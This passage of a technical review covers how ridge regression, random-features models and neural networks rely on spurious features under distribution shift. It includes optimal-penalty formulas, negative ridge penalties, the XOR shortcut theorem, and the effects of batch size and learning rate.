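The vector τ(Σ + τI)⁻¹θ is the part of the true coefficients that shrinkage removes. The bias measures the error on the test inputs that results from removing it. The extra FΣ appears because the signal the model fails to fit acts as additional noise in a finite sample. F converts noise in the training labels into test error, and it falls to zero as the sample grows.

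The last two terms involve the change in the best rule, θ′ − θ. The irreducible error is the loss of a model that learned the old rule perfectly. The shift bias is negative if shrinkage moves the coefficients towards the new rule, and positive if it moves them away.

The formula also applies when the label is a nonlinear function of the inputs, since θ can then be the best linear approximation. The inputs must be linear mixtures of independent variables with moderately light tails, and the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix must stay between two positive limits.

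### Three test correlations

In the running example, changing the correlation does not change θ, so the shift bias is zero and the irreducible error is the label noise, 0.25. The table gives the other two terms for n = 4d and many pairs.

| Test correlation | λ | Bias | Variance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.092 | 0.386 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.694 | 0.944 |
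| 0 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.149 | 0.544 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.139 | 1.389 |
| −0.8 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.207 | 0.702 |

In every case, the penalty removes more variance than it adds bias. The benefit is largest under the reversed correlation, where the loss falls by almost half.

For unpenalised regression on Gaussian inputs, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give an exact result that explains the large variances. With p inputs, the loss above the label noise is

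σ² · p/(n − p − 1)

times the average, over the training eigenvectors, of the test variance divided by the training variance. Along the short axis of the ellipse, the training variance is 0.2. The test variance there is 1 at zero correlation and 1.8 at the reversed correlation, which gives ratios of 5 and 9. The fitted coefficients are noisiest in this direction, and the shifted data make that noise matter much more. If the correlation rose to 0.9 instead, the average ratio would be 0.78 and the unpenalised loss would fall to 0.44.

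In the running example, the loss is linear in the test correlation. Each 0.1 drop in the correlation adds 0.056 to the loss without a penalty and 0.020 with λ = 0.125. By this measure, the ridge model is less sensitive to the correlation, although its C is higher. Most of the unpenalised model's weight on s is in directions that C does not measure, and weight in those directions raises the loss just as much after a shift.

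How the penalised and unpenalised models compare depends on the sample size. With unlimited data, the unpenalised model has a loss of 0.25 at every correlation, while a penalty of λ = 0.125 gives losses of 0.27, 0.33 and 0.38 at correlations of 0.8, 0 and −0.8. With ten samples per input (n = 20d), λ = 0.125 is already too large. At zero correlation, the loss is 0.37 with this penalty, 0.33 without one, and 0.32 with the best penalty, λ = 0.025.

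### Why one penalty suits all three correlations

When n = 4d, λ = 0.125 is the best choice for each of the three correlations. This follows from a result of Patil and colleagues about true coefficients that favour no direction. Suppose θ is random, with an expected squared length of α² spread equally over all directions, and let Σ̂ be the sample covariance of the training inputs. Under a covariate shift, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to λ is

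2(λα² − σ²p/n) · (1/p) tr[(Σ̂ + λI)⁻³Σ̂Σ′].

The test covariance appears only in the trace, which is positive for every Σ′. The sign of the derivative therefore depends only on the first factor, and the loss is lowest at

λ = σ²p/(nα²).

The result is exact for any fixed set of training inputs. A covariate shift changes how much a poor λ increases the test error, but not which λ is best.

The coefficients in the running example are fixed, with all their weight on x, but they effectively meet the condition because half of their squared length lies along the long axes and half along the short ones. The test covariance has the same axes, so the two halves do not interact, and the formula again gives 0.125.

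The halves stop being equal when x and s have different variances. If s has a variance of 0.25 and the training correlation is still 0.8, the best λ is about 0.11 when the test correlation is also 0.8, 0.13 when it is zero and 0.14 when it is −0.8. If s has a variance of 4, the best λ is between 0.08 and 0.09 in all three cases. The result therefore no longer holds exactly, but ignoring the shift causes only a small error in this example. Patil and colleagues warn that evenly spread coefficients are unrealistic in general, and a less even signal can change the sign of the best penalty.

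### When the best penalty is negative

Patil and colleagues prove that the best λ under a covariate shift is never negative when there are fewer inputs than samples. An unpenalised fit then has no bias, and a negative λ would add both bias and variance.

With more inputs than samples, the fit has an implicit penalty even at λ = 0, and a negative λ can offset part of it. Suppose the training inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The best λ is then negative if

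θᵀΣ′θ > t · (‖θ‖² + σ²(1 + τ₀)³/τ₀³),

where t is the average variance of the test inputs and τ₀ is the implicit penalty, which here equals the number of inputs per sample minus 1. (The paper also divides θᵀΣ′θ and ‖θ‖² by the number of inputs, but the formula for the loss leads to the scaling shown here.) The condition holds when the test inputs vary mainly along the true coefficients, where shrinkage does most harm, and the labels have little noise.

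A change in the correlation alone never satisfies this condition, because it leaves both θᵀΣ′θ and t at 1. If instead the variance of the core inputs doubles at test time, with two inputs per sample, the left side becomes 2 and the right side becomes 1.5 · (1 + 8σ²). The best λ is then negative only if the noise variance σ² is below about 0.04, whereas the running example has a noise variance of 0.25.

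In *A Ridge Too Far*, Kim and Oh (2025) describe a negative penalty as anti-shrinkage. A penalty λ multiplies the least-squares coefficient along an eigenvector with variance v by v/(v + λ). When λ is negative, this factor exceeds 1 and is largest where v is smallest. With unlimited data and λ = −0.1, the running example's coefficient grows by 6 per cent along the long axis and doubles along the short one. The weights become 1.53 on x and −0.47 on s, so the model subtracts the spurious feature. Its loss at the reversed correlation is 1.15, compared with 0.25 without a penalty.

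λ must also stay above a limit. With fewer inputs than samples, the limit is minus the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance, since below it the training objective has no minimum. With more inputs than samples, that eigenvalue is zero, but the formula w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + nλI)⁻¹G still works for slightly negative λ. In the running example with two inputs per sample, the limit is about −0.08. Setting λ = −0.05 reduces τ from 0.60 to 0.44, which barely changes C but raises the in-distribution loss from 0.97 to 1.28.

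Kim and Oh argue for anti-shrinkage in small samples when the signal lies in low-variance directions and the model already shrinks too much. In their synthetic and semi-synthetic experiments, it helps only in such cases. Half of the signal in the running example lies in low-variance directions, but the best λ at n = 4d is positive because the labels are noisy and estimates along those directions are poor.

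### When the best rule changes as well

A change in the rule can make a negative penalty the best choice even with fewer inputs than samples. Patil and colleagues show that, when label noise is negligible, this happens under regression shift if

θ′ᵀΣ²(Σ + τI)⁻²θ > θᵀΣ²(Σ + τI)⁻²θ

for every τ ≥ 0. The simplest case is θ′ = 2θ, where every effect is twice as strong at test time, so longer coefficients predict better. In a simulation of this case with two samples per input, the best λ was negative and close to its lower limit. With more inputs than samples, the theorem has a further condition, which requires the signal to lie mostly in high-variance directions relative to the noise.

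A noisy core feature can have the opposite effect. The earlier case had unlimited data and a reading of x with noise variance 0.6. When the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0, the best weights change from 0.375 on the reading and 0.5 on s to 0.625 and 0. The unpenalised model keeps the old weights and has a loss of 0.975. With λ = 0.6, the bias adds 0.03 but the shift bias subtracts 0.13, so the loss falls to 0.87. The penalty helps because it shrinks the weight on s, and the best value of that weight is now 0.

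In this example, the best λ is 0 at the training correlation, so tuning on the training distribution would choose no penalty. The best λ is about 0.7 at zero correlation and about 2.4 at a correlation of −0.8. Even then, the loss is 1.16, not far below the 1.25 of a model that always predicts zero.

### Removing digits from the test set

Patil and colleagues also looked for negative penalties on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They computed 1,000 random features of each image and trained on 64 images to predict the digit as a number from 0 to 9. They then removed some digits from the test set and recorded the λ with the lowest loss, averaged over 100 training samples.

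| Digits removed from the test set | Best λ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3, 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.44 |

The last entry in the table really is positive, as the paper's appendix confirms, although the table's caption describes a steady move towards negative values. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the 1s, which the model predicts relatively well, weakens the alignment between the signal and the test inputs.

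The experiment shows that a shift can change the sign of the best penalty in real images. It does not separate covariate shift from regression shift, because the best linear rule for the remaining digits can differ from the one for all ten, even though an image still determines its digit after the removal. The reversal in the last row also means the size of a shift is a poor guide to the right λ.

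### More data with the right penalty

Without a penalty, more data can make predictions worse. In the running example, the loss at zero correlation is 1.17 with two inputs per sample, grows without limit as the ratio of inputs to samples approaches one, and is 0.94 with one input for every two samples. With the best λ at each ratio, the corresponding losses are 0.92, 0.73 and 0.54.

Patil and colleagues prove that this improvement is general. If λ is chosen to minimise the loss on the shifted data, that loss never rises as the number of inputs per sample falls, under any covariate or regression shift their assumptions allow. The search for λ may include negative values.

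The proof uses a link between ridge regression and subsampling. In high dimension, averaging many models fitted to random subsets of the data gives the same loss as a single ridge fit to all the data with a larger λ. For a given subset size, averaging over subsets of a larger dataset cannot increase the loss. Some λ on the larger dataset therefore does at least as well as the best λ on the smaller one.

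The theorem assumes that the modeller knows the best λ for the shifted data. A fixed λ does not guarantee the same improvement, even without a shift.

### Wider random-features models

Widening a random-features model can also reduce its loss after a shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues studied random-features regression under covariate shift, with evenly spread true coefficients and widths proportional to the sample size. They call one shift harder than another if it puts relatively more of the test variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. In the running example, a lower test correlation makes the shift harder in this sense.

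When training and test inputs have the same total variance, harder shifts increase the bias at every width. They also increase the total loss if the label noise is at most μ̃²/μ₁², which measures how non-linear the activation is. The running example does not meet this condition, because the ratio is only about 0.07 for tanh, but its loss still rises as the correlation falls. The table shows results from the formulas of Tripuraneni and colleagues for a tanh model with n = 4d and no explicit penalty.

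| Number of random features | Loss at 0.8 | Loss at 0 | Loss at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.72 | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| Very large | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The wider model has a lower loss at every correlation, and its loss rises less when the correlation changes. The gap between the losses at correlations of 0.8 and 0 is 0.21, compared with 0.41 for the narrower model. The average C is still the same at both widths, because the extra features reduce only the variance that comes from drawing features at random.

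Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that both improvements hold generally for unpenalised models with more features than samples. They also show that, as the width grows, the shifted loss is an exact linear function of the ordinary loss, with a slope above 1 for hard shifts and below 1 for easy ones. In the running example, when the ordinary loss falls by 0.1, the shifted loss falls by 0.16 at zero correlation and by 0.23 at the reversed correlation. The researchers point to a similar pattern in image classifiers, whose accuracy improved more on greyscale test images than on ordinary ones, and less on images that human annotators easily agreed on.

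The linear relation does not hold when there are fewer features than samples. The theory also covers only squared loss, so it does not contradict the finding that large reweighted classifiers do worse on small groups.

### Tuning without data from the shifted distribution

Tripuraneni and colleagues compared tuning the penalty λ on the training distribution with tuning it on the shifted one. In narrow models and under hard shifts, tuning on the shifted distribution gave a much larger penalty. When λ was tuned on the training distribution, the loss on the shifted distribution could also rise for a while as the model widened. With about two features per sample, both methods gave nearly the same penalty, and in the limit of very wide models they agree exactly.

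In that limit, the best total penalty in the running example is again 0.125. The tanh activation supplies 0.037, so the best explicit penalty is 0.088. An activation that is nearly a step supplies about 0.28, which exceeds the best total, so the best explicit penalty is negative.

For linear and very wide models, ordinary tuning can therefore find the right λ without any shifted data, provided the true coefficients are evenly spread and the rule does not change. Patil and colleagues point to generalised cross-validation, which estimates the loss on new data from the training errors. Such methods can also search negative values of λ. Kim and Oh propose using an estimate of the prediction error to choose λ from the full range. Their estimate is for data from the training distribution, so it can show that the model shrinks too much there, but not that a future shift requires a different penalty.

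When the coefficients are not evenly spread, the best λ depends on Σ′. Unlabelled inputs from the new environment are enough to estimate this covariance. Under a pure covariate shift, everything else in the formula for the loss comes from the training distribution, though θ is hard to estimate with few samples. Patil and colleagues leave tuning λ from data to future work.

A modeller who lacks even unlabelled inputs can still calculate the best λ for a range of plausible correlations and check how much the choice matters. When s has variance 0.25, choosing the best λ for a correlation of −0.8 instead of the best λ for 0.8 raises the in-distribution loss by only about 0.001.

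Bombari and Mondelli suggest, but do not test, training several models with different values of λ or different stopping times. These models would rely on x and s to different degrees. A modeller could use their disagreements to find training cases in which the two features conflict, then give those cases more weight in a second round of training. In the running example, the modeller would first have to rescale the outputs, because a heavier penalty also causes disagreement by shrinking the predictions.

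A modeller cannot choose λ by any of these methods when the core feature is noisy, because unlabelled inputs from the new environment do not show how the best rule has changed. The modeller also needs an outside estimate of the noise or some labelled cases from that environment.

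## Neural networks that learn the shortcut first

The theory so far covers models that combine fixed features, either the inputs themselves or random functions of them. A neural network also changes its features during training, and it can learn the spurious feature s long before it learns the core feature x.

### Two-layer networks with almost no penalty

Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on photographs of boats and trucks, and on coloured zeros and ones whose colour matched the digit in about 93 per cent of the training images. The networks had ReLU hidden units, which output max(0, u) for an input u, and were trained with squared loss for 1,000 passes through the data at a range of penalties λ. With a large λ, spurious reliance C fell towards zero, as it does in ridge regression. With λ near zero, C stayed clearly positive, unlike in linear regression with enough samples.

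They explain the results by the implicit penalty of a wide random-features model, which reproduces the shape of the curves for the digits. Other causes may contribute. Stopping training after 1,000 passes can also act as a penalty. Each digit image has 2,352 pixel values and the standard training set has only 1,000 images, so a linear interpolator might also rely on colour. The photographs give a cleaner comparison because there are 10,000 of them, each with only 3,072 pixel values. A random-features model also cannot show what happens when a network learns its own features.

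### An XOR label with a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network that has to learn its features in order to use x at all. Every input is 1 or −1, and the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two core inputs,

g = −x₁x₂,

which is 1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Another input, s, agrees with the label except in a share q of cases, the minority. The remaining d − 3 inputs are coin flips. The correlation between s and g is 1 − 2q, so q = 0.1 gives the running example's value of 0.8.

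The inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so s has no advantage in variance and whitening would change nothing. A linear model relies on s because x₁ and x₂ each have zero covariance with the label. The best linear rule has a weight of 1 − 2q on s and 0 on every other input. A very wide random-features model predicts like ridge regression when the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so it would also be limited to s.

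The network has p hidden units and the output

f(z) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼᵀz).

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss trains both the input weights wⱼ and the output weights aⱼ. Each step uses a fresh batch and no example is repeated, so the network cannot fail as large reweighted classifiers do, by memorising the minority examples.

### Why the shortcut gets the early gradient

At the start, the output is close to zero for every input, so all examples have the same weight in the gradient. Under their scaling of the loss, a step then moves a unit's input weights in proportion to

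a · E[g z · 1(wᵀz > 0)],

where the last factor is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise.

The average of g·s is 1 − 2q and a unit is active about half the time, so the push on its weight for s is about a(1 − 2q)/2. With q = 0.1, the push is about 0.4a, even if that weight is currently zero.

For x₁, the product g·x₁ equals −x₂, so the push is −a times the average of x₂ over the cases where the unit is active. That average is zero unless the unit already has some weight on x₂, and that weight grows only through the weight on x₁. With random starting weights spread over d inputs, a typical push on x₁ is about 0.4a/√d in size, or 0.04a with 100 inputs and 0.004a with 10,000. A linear shortcut therefore has a head start over XOR that grows with the number of inputs.

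### The phases of training

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases and bound the length of each. The lengths below omit constant factors, and η is the learning rate (the size of each gradient step).

- Phase Ia lasts √(log d/d)/η steps. In each hidden unit, the weight on s takes the same sign as the output weight, if it did not have it already.
- Phase Ib lasts log log d/η steps. With the signs aligned, the weights on s grow exponentially. By the end, the network's prediction matches s on almost every input.
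- Phase II takes up most of the training. The weights on s keep growing, but more slowly, and the weights on XOR barely move.

The network learns XOR slowly in Phase I, and in Phase II the shortcut also hinders that learning in two ways. First, as in gradient starvation, only misclassified examples still have a large gradient, and here those are the few minority examples. Second, the gradient towards XOR depends on x₁ and x₂ affecting whether a unit is active, but once the weight on s dominates a unit, s alone determines whether it is active.

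### The theorem and its vanishing minority

Theorem 3.2 covers the result at the end of Phase II. After about log d/η steps, or slightly fewer if the starting weights are larger, the following holds with probability at least 1 − d^(−K) for a large constant K:

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−K), minority accuracy ≤ d^(−K).

The worst-group error therefore approaches 100 per cent as the number of inputs grows. The analysis builds on an earlier proof by Glasgow that the same kind of network learns XOR in about this many steps when there is no shortcut. The theorem does not rule out the network learning XOR with more training.

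The main condition is that the minority share must vanish: q has to shrink faster than 1/log d. Only Phase II requires this. As long as s dominates, its weights grow at a rate proportional to

1 − q − 1/(1 + exp(−m)),

where m is the average margin on the majority. Growth stops when m reaches log((1 − q)/q), which is the log-odds of the label given s. At that point, the many small errors on the majority and the few large ones on the minority pull equally hard in opposite directions. For q = 0.1 this happens at m = 2.2. The proof needs s to keep growing until m is about log log d, and a fixed minority share would stop it earlier once d is large enough.

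Other conditions of the theorem require impractical sizes. Ignoring constants, with 100 inputs and starting weight vectors of length 0.01, it requires more than 2,000 hidden units and batches of more than nine billion examples. The simulations used ten units and batches of 5,000 and went through the same phases at q = 0.1, so the phases do not seem to depend on those extreme sizes.

### With a fixed correlation, XOR arrives late and the shortcut stays

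When q is large enough and does not vanish, the simulated network eventually learns XOR. Its weights on s first rise exponentially, then overshoot the balance point and decline. This decline weakens the suppression, and several units learn XOR around step 500. With a larger minority, more units learn it, and the network eventually classifies both groups perfectly.

The hidden units split into separate groups, some with large weights on XOR and small weights on s, and others with the reverse. The network therefore keeps the shortcut after learning the correct rule, even when the minority is large.

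Worst-group error would miss this. For example, if the output were 2g + s, the margin would be 3 on the majority and 1 on the minority, so the network would make no errors, but C would still be 0.8 at q = 0.1. Such a network might fall back on s if test inputs made x₁ or x₂ hard to read.

LaBonte and Muthukumar do not have a full theory for a fixed q, but they analyse an idealised single unit. Suppose that the weight on s has reached its balance point and that the weight on XOR has a small value c. The weight on XOR then grows exponentially at the rate

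R = 2q(1 − q) · log((1 − q)/q),

and it overtakes the weight on s after log(√m/c)/(ηR) steps, where m is again log((1 − q)/q). The table evaluates this for c = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05.

| Minority share q | Correlation of s with g | Rate R | Steps until XOR overtakes s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.091 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.014 | 11,400 |

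Up to a correlation of 0.8, a stronger shortcut adds little delay, but beyond that the delay grows roughly in inverse proportion to the minority share. The step counts are probably too low. In the ten-unit simulation with q = 0.1 that illustrates the phases, the weights on XOR stayed small throughout the run.

### The relative complexity of the two features

XOR is the parity of two bits, and s alone is the parity of one. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) extend the comparison by varying how complex the spurious feature is relative to the core feature. In their parity data, the label is the parity of one set of bits, and the spurious attribute is the parity of a smaller set. The number of bits a model must combine therefore measures simplicity in a way that does not depend on variance or units.

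They found that the network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or its correlation with the label was stronger. The network formed separate subnetworks for the two features, and the spurious one remained after the network fully learned the core feature. The XOR theorem proves the slowdown in one case, and the accompanying simulations reproduce the subnetworks. Qiu and colleagues also analysed XOR features theoretically, but they trained the layers separately and did not derive the final test error.

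A condition from Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combines simplicity and correlation. It applies to very wide networks that behave like linear models in their parameters. If b_s and b_x are the strengths of the two features, the network learns s first when

b_s(1 − 2q) > b_x.

At a correlation of 0.8, s has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as x. The linear running example gives the same threshold if strength means variance. When gradient descent starts from zero in that example, s initially contributes more to the output than x if the variance of s exceeds 1.25.

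Under this condition, the expected output is right on the majority and wrong on the minority for some initial period, so an example's group can be inferred from its loss. A method called Just Train Twice uses this by training a first model briefly, then giving the examples it misclassifies more weight in a second round. The first round should last at least as long as Phase I in the XOR analysis, because before that the errors may have little to do with the minority. A further difficulty, which Qiu and colleagues found, is that the phases of learning s and learning x do not always separate.

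Fazla and Hashemi checked what a 50-layer image network learns first when trained on Waterbirds. They showed it whole pictures, birds without backgrounds and backgrounds without birds. For landbirds on land, the output for the background alone settled much faster than the output for the bird alone. They then trained one model to rely more heavily on the shortcut and another to learn what the first had missed, and used both models' losses to choose training examples. An ordinary network trained on the selected 10 per cent of the data had a worst-group accuracy 11.33 per cent higher than before.

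### Full batches and small batches

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) are more hopeful about SGD in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. In their model, gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours core features.

In one game-theoretic model of training, the network already contains one subnetwork for the core feature and another for the shortcut. Each training example is a player with two strategies, which are to have its gradient mainly train the core subnetwork or the shortcut subnetwork. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch at random.

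The payoffs depend on how far each subnetwork has been trained. In the following example, the core subnetwork is untrained, the shortcut subnetwork is 40 per cent trained, and the parameter that sets how strongly each strategy affects the other subnetwork is 0.5.

| Strategy of the example | Everyone else trains the core | Everyone else trains the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

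Everyone would do best if all the examples trained the core subnetwork. But a single example that switches to the core while the rest train the shortcut makes its own loss worse. With full batches, the core strategy pays more only if over 57 per cent of the examples already use it. It is therefore easier for random switches to tip the population towards the shortcut than away from it, and Theorem 11 proves that the shortcut wins in the long run. This requires that the shortcut subnetwork is not too far ahead of the core one. (The paper prints the condition with the two subnetworks exchanged, but its payoff formulas lead to this version.)

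With small batches, a few core examples can land in the same batch by chance and get the high payoff. Theorem 12 proves that all examples eventually adopt the core strategy if the dataset is large enough, but it does not bound how long this takes. If 10 per cent of the examples use the core strategy, about one in 270 batches of four passes the 57 per cent mark. With batches of 128, this practically never happens.

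Li and colleagues also modelled the two kinds of noise with a differential equation. When the shortcut subnetwork started well ahead of the core one, the shortcut strategy dominated under weak batch noise, but the core strategy dominated when batch noise was four times as strong. Noise in the data had the opposite effect, because the network fitted the noise instead of continuing to learn the core feature.

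Their main experiment used coloured digits in which the colour matched the class in 90 per cent of cases, again a correlation of 0.8. Colour accounted for 25 per cent of the variance in the images and digit class for 17 per cent. Networks trained with full batches and with batches of 128 both fitted the training data perfectly. The examples' gradients clustered by colour with full batches and by digit class with small ones. Test accuracy was 97.10 per cent with full batches and 98.06 per cent with small ones, but the test data had the same correlation as the training data, so this difference is weak evidence about reliance on colour. In a more relevant comparison, which used pairs of images in which colour and digit class conflict, smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour and noise in the images increased it.

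These results do not contradict the XOR theorem, because the two theories make different assumptions:

| | XOR theorem | Game-theoretic model |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetworks | Emerge in simulations | Assumed from the start |
| Loss | Logistic | Squared |
| Data | Fresh examples at every step | A fixed dataset |
| Batch noise | Negligible, since batches are huge | Decides the outcome |
| Minority share | Vanishes | No such condition |
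| Training time | Finite | Unlimited |

The XOR theorem is about SGD, but its batches are so large that training closely follows the full gradient. Its result is therefore closer to the full-batch case of Li and colleagues. The hardest step in the XOR problem is forming a core feature from almost nothing. The game has no such step because its core subnetwork exists from the beginning.

### Large learning rates

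A large learning rate also makes training noisier. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at many learning rates, usually until the networks fitted all the training data. The researchers measured accuracy on test sets in which the spurious attribute was independent of the label.

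On parity data with a 10 per cent minority, a small fully connected network's accuracy ranged from 55 to 86 per cent across learning rates from 0.01 to 0.75, and higher rates did better. The XOR theorem does not cover such large rates because it requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

The researchers compared the learning rate with other settings for an 18-layer image network. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in per cent, over the values they tried. Colored MNIST has coloured digits. MNIST-CIFAR joins a digit to a photograph, and the photograph determines the label. Double MNIST joins two digits, and the brighter one is spurious. The minority share was 10 per cent in MNIST-CIFAR and 2.5 per cent in the other two.

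| What varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 24.3–47.5 | 88.1–96.4 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3 | 26.0–46.2 | 85.4–96.6 |
| Squared penalty | 71.7–89.7 | 24.2–47.1 | 86.8–97.1 |
| Squared penalty, with a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3 | 46.9–48.3 | 96.7–97.8 |

Changing only the learning rate shifted accuracy by 8 to 23 percentage points, even though every network fitted its training data. The best batch size and the best squared penalty were almost as accurate as the best learning rate, and slightly more accurate on Double MNIST. Part of the argument for large learning rates over these alternatives is that they also make the trained networks easier to compress.

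The effect of the learning rate also depends on the model. On Colored MNIST, accuracy ranged from 56 to 86 per cent for a 50-layer network but only from 73 to 76 per cent for a fully connected one. The learning rate made no difference for a fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR. On CelebA, changing it raised a pre-trained transformer's worst-group accuracy from 41 to only 48 per cent.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make the outputs grow quickly while the network still relies on s, so it makes confident mistakes on the minority. They prove that the minority's loss becomes much larger than the majority's as the outputs grow, which amounts to reweighting the data without group labels.

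For a network that uses only s, a 10 per cent minority supplies 23 per cent of the total gradient weight when the margins are 1 on the majority and −1 on the minority. Its share rises to 69 per cent at margins of 3 and −3, and to 94 per cent at 5 and −5. The two groups contribute equally at 2.2 and −2.2, the same point at which the shortcut stops growing in the XOR model. Small steps approach this point gradually, but a large step can overshoot it, and the minority then dominates the next updates.

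The minority's peak share of the loss during training correlated very strongly with test accuracy, which supports this mechanism. This evidence is only correlational, and the researchers say they lack a complete explanation. They also saw large updates reset hidden units that had come to depend on the spurious feature. In the XOR simulations, by contrast, the shortcut survived. Those runs used a single learning rate, so the step size might explain the difference.

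A high learning rate seems to matter mainly early in training. On CIFAR-10, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 within about the first 1,000 steps preserved nearly all of the gain in ordinary test accuracy.

### Present but underweighted core features

If a network learns both features in separate subnetworks, it may be enough to change how the last layer combines them. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting, which refits only the last layer of the trained network, using data in which s no longer predicts the label. This works only if the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Menon and colleagues' 2021 results had already suggested that changing the last layer could be enough.

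Later work supports the assumption in small models. In the XOR simulations with a fixed correlation, a new last layer could switch off the units that respond to s and keep those that respond to XOR. Qiu and colleagues also conclude that their separate subnetworks explain why the method succeeds.

Li and colleagues tested whether a network trained on coloured digits represents digit class and colour in separate units. They froze everything except the last layer, then refitted that layer once to predict the digit class and once to predict the colour. An absolute-value penalty kept the number of non-zero weights small. Of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, the digit predictor used three and the colour predictor used one other. The penalty favours such sparse solutions, so the test shows that a few separate units are enough for these predictions, but other units may also carry information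 about both features.

Refitting would fail under the conditions of the XOR theorem, where, for almost every input, s alone determines which hidden units are active. For a fixed s, every active unit is a linear function of the other inputs, and no weighted sum of linear functions equals XOR. The last hidden layer therefore lacks the core feature, and refitting on balanced data cannot restore it. A pre-trained network is in a better position because it may have useful core features before it encounters the spurious correlation.

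Training choices also affect how much information about the core features can be recovered from a network. Barsbey and colleagues measured how selectively units in the last hidden layer respond to the true class, on test data without the spurious correlation. For the 18-layer network on Colored MNIST, this index rose with the learning rate, from 0.38 to 0.63. A low learning rate therefore leaves the network with weaker core features, in addition to any error in how the last layer weights them.
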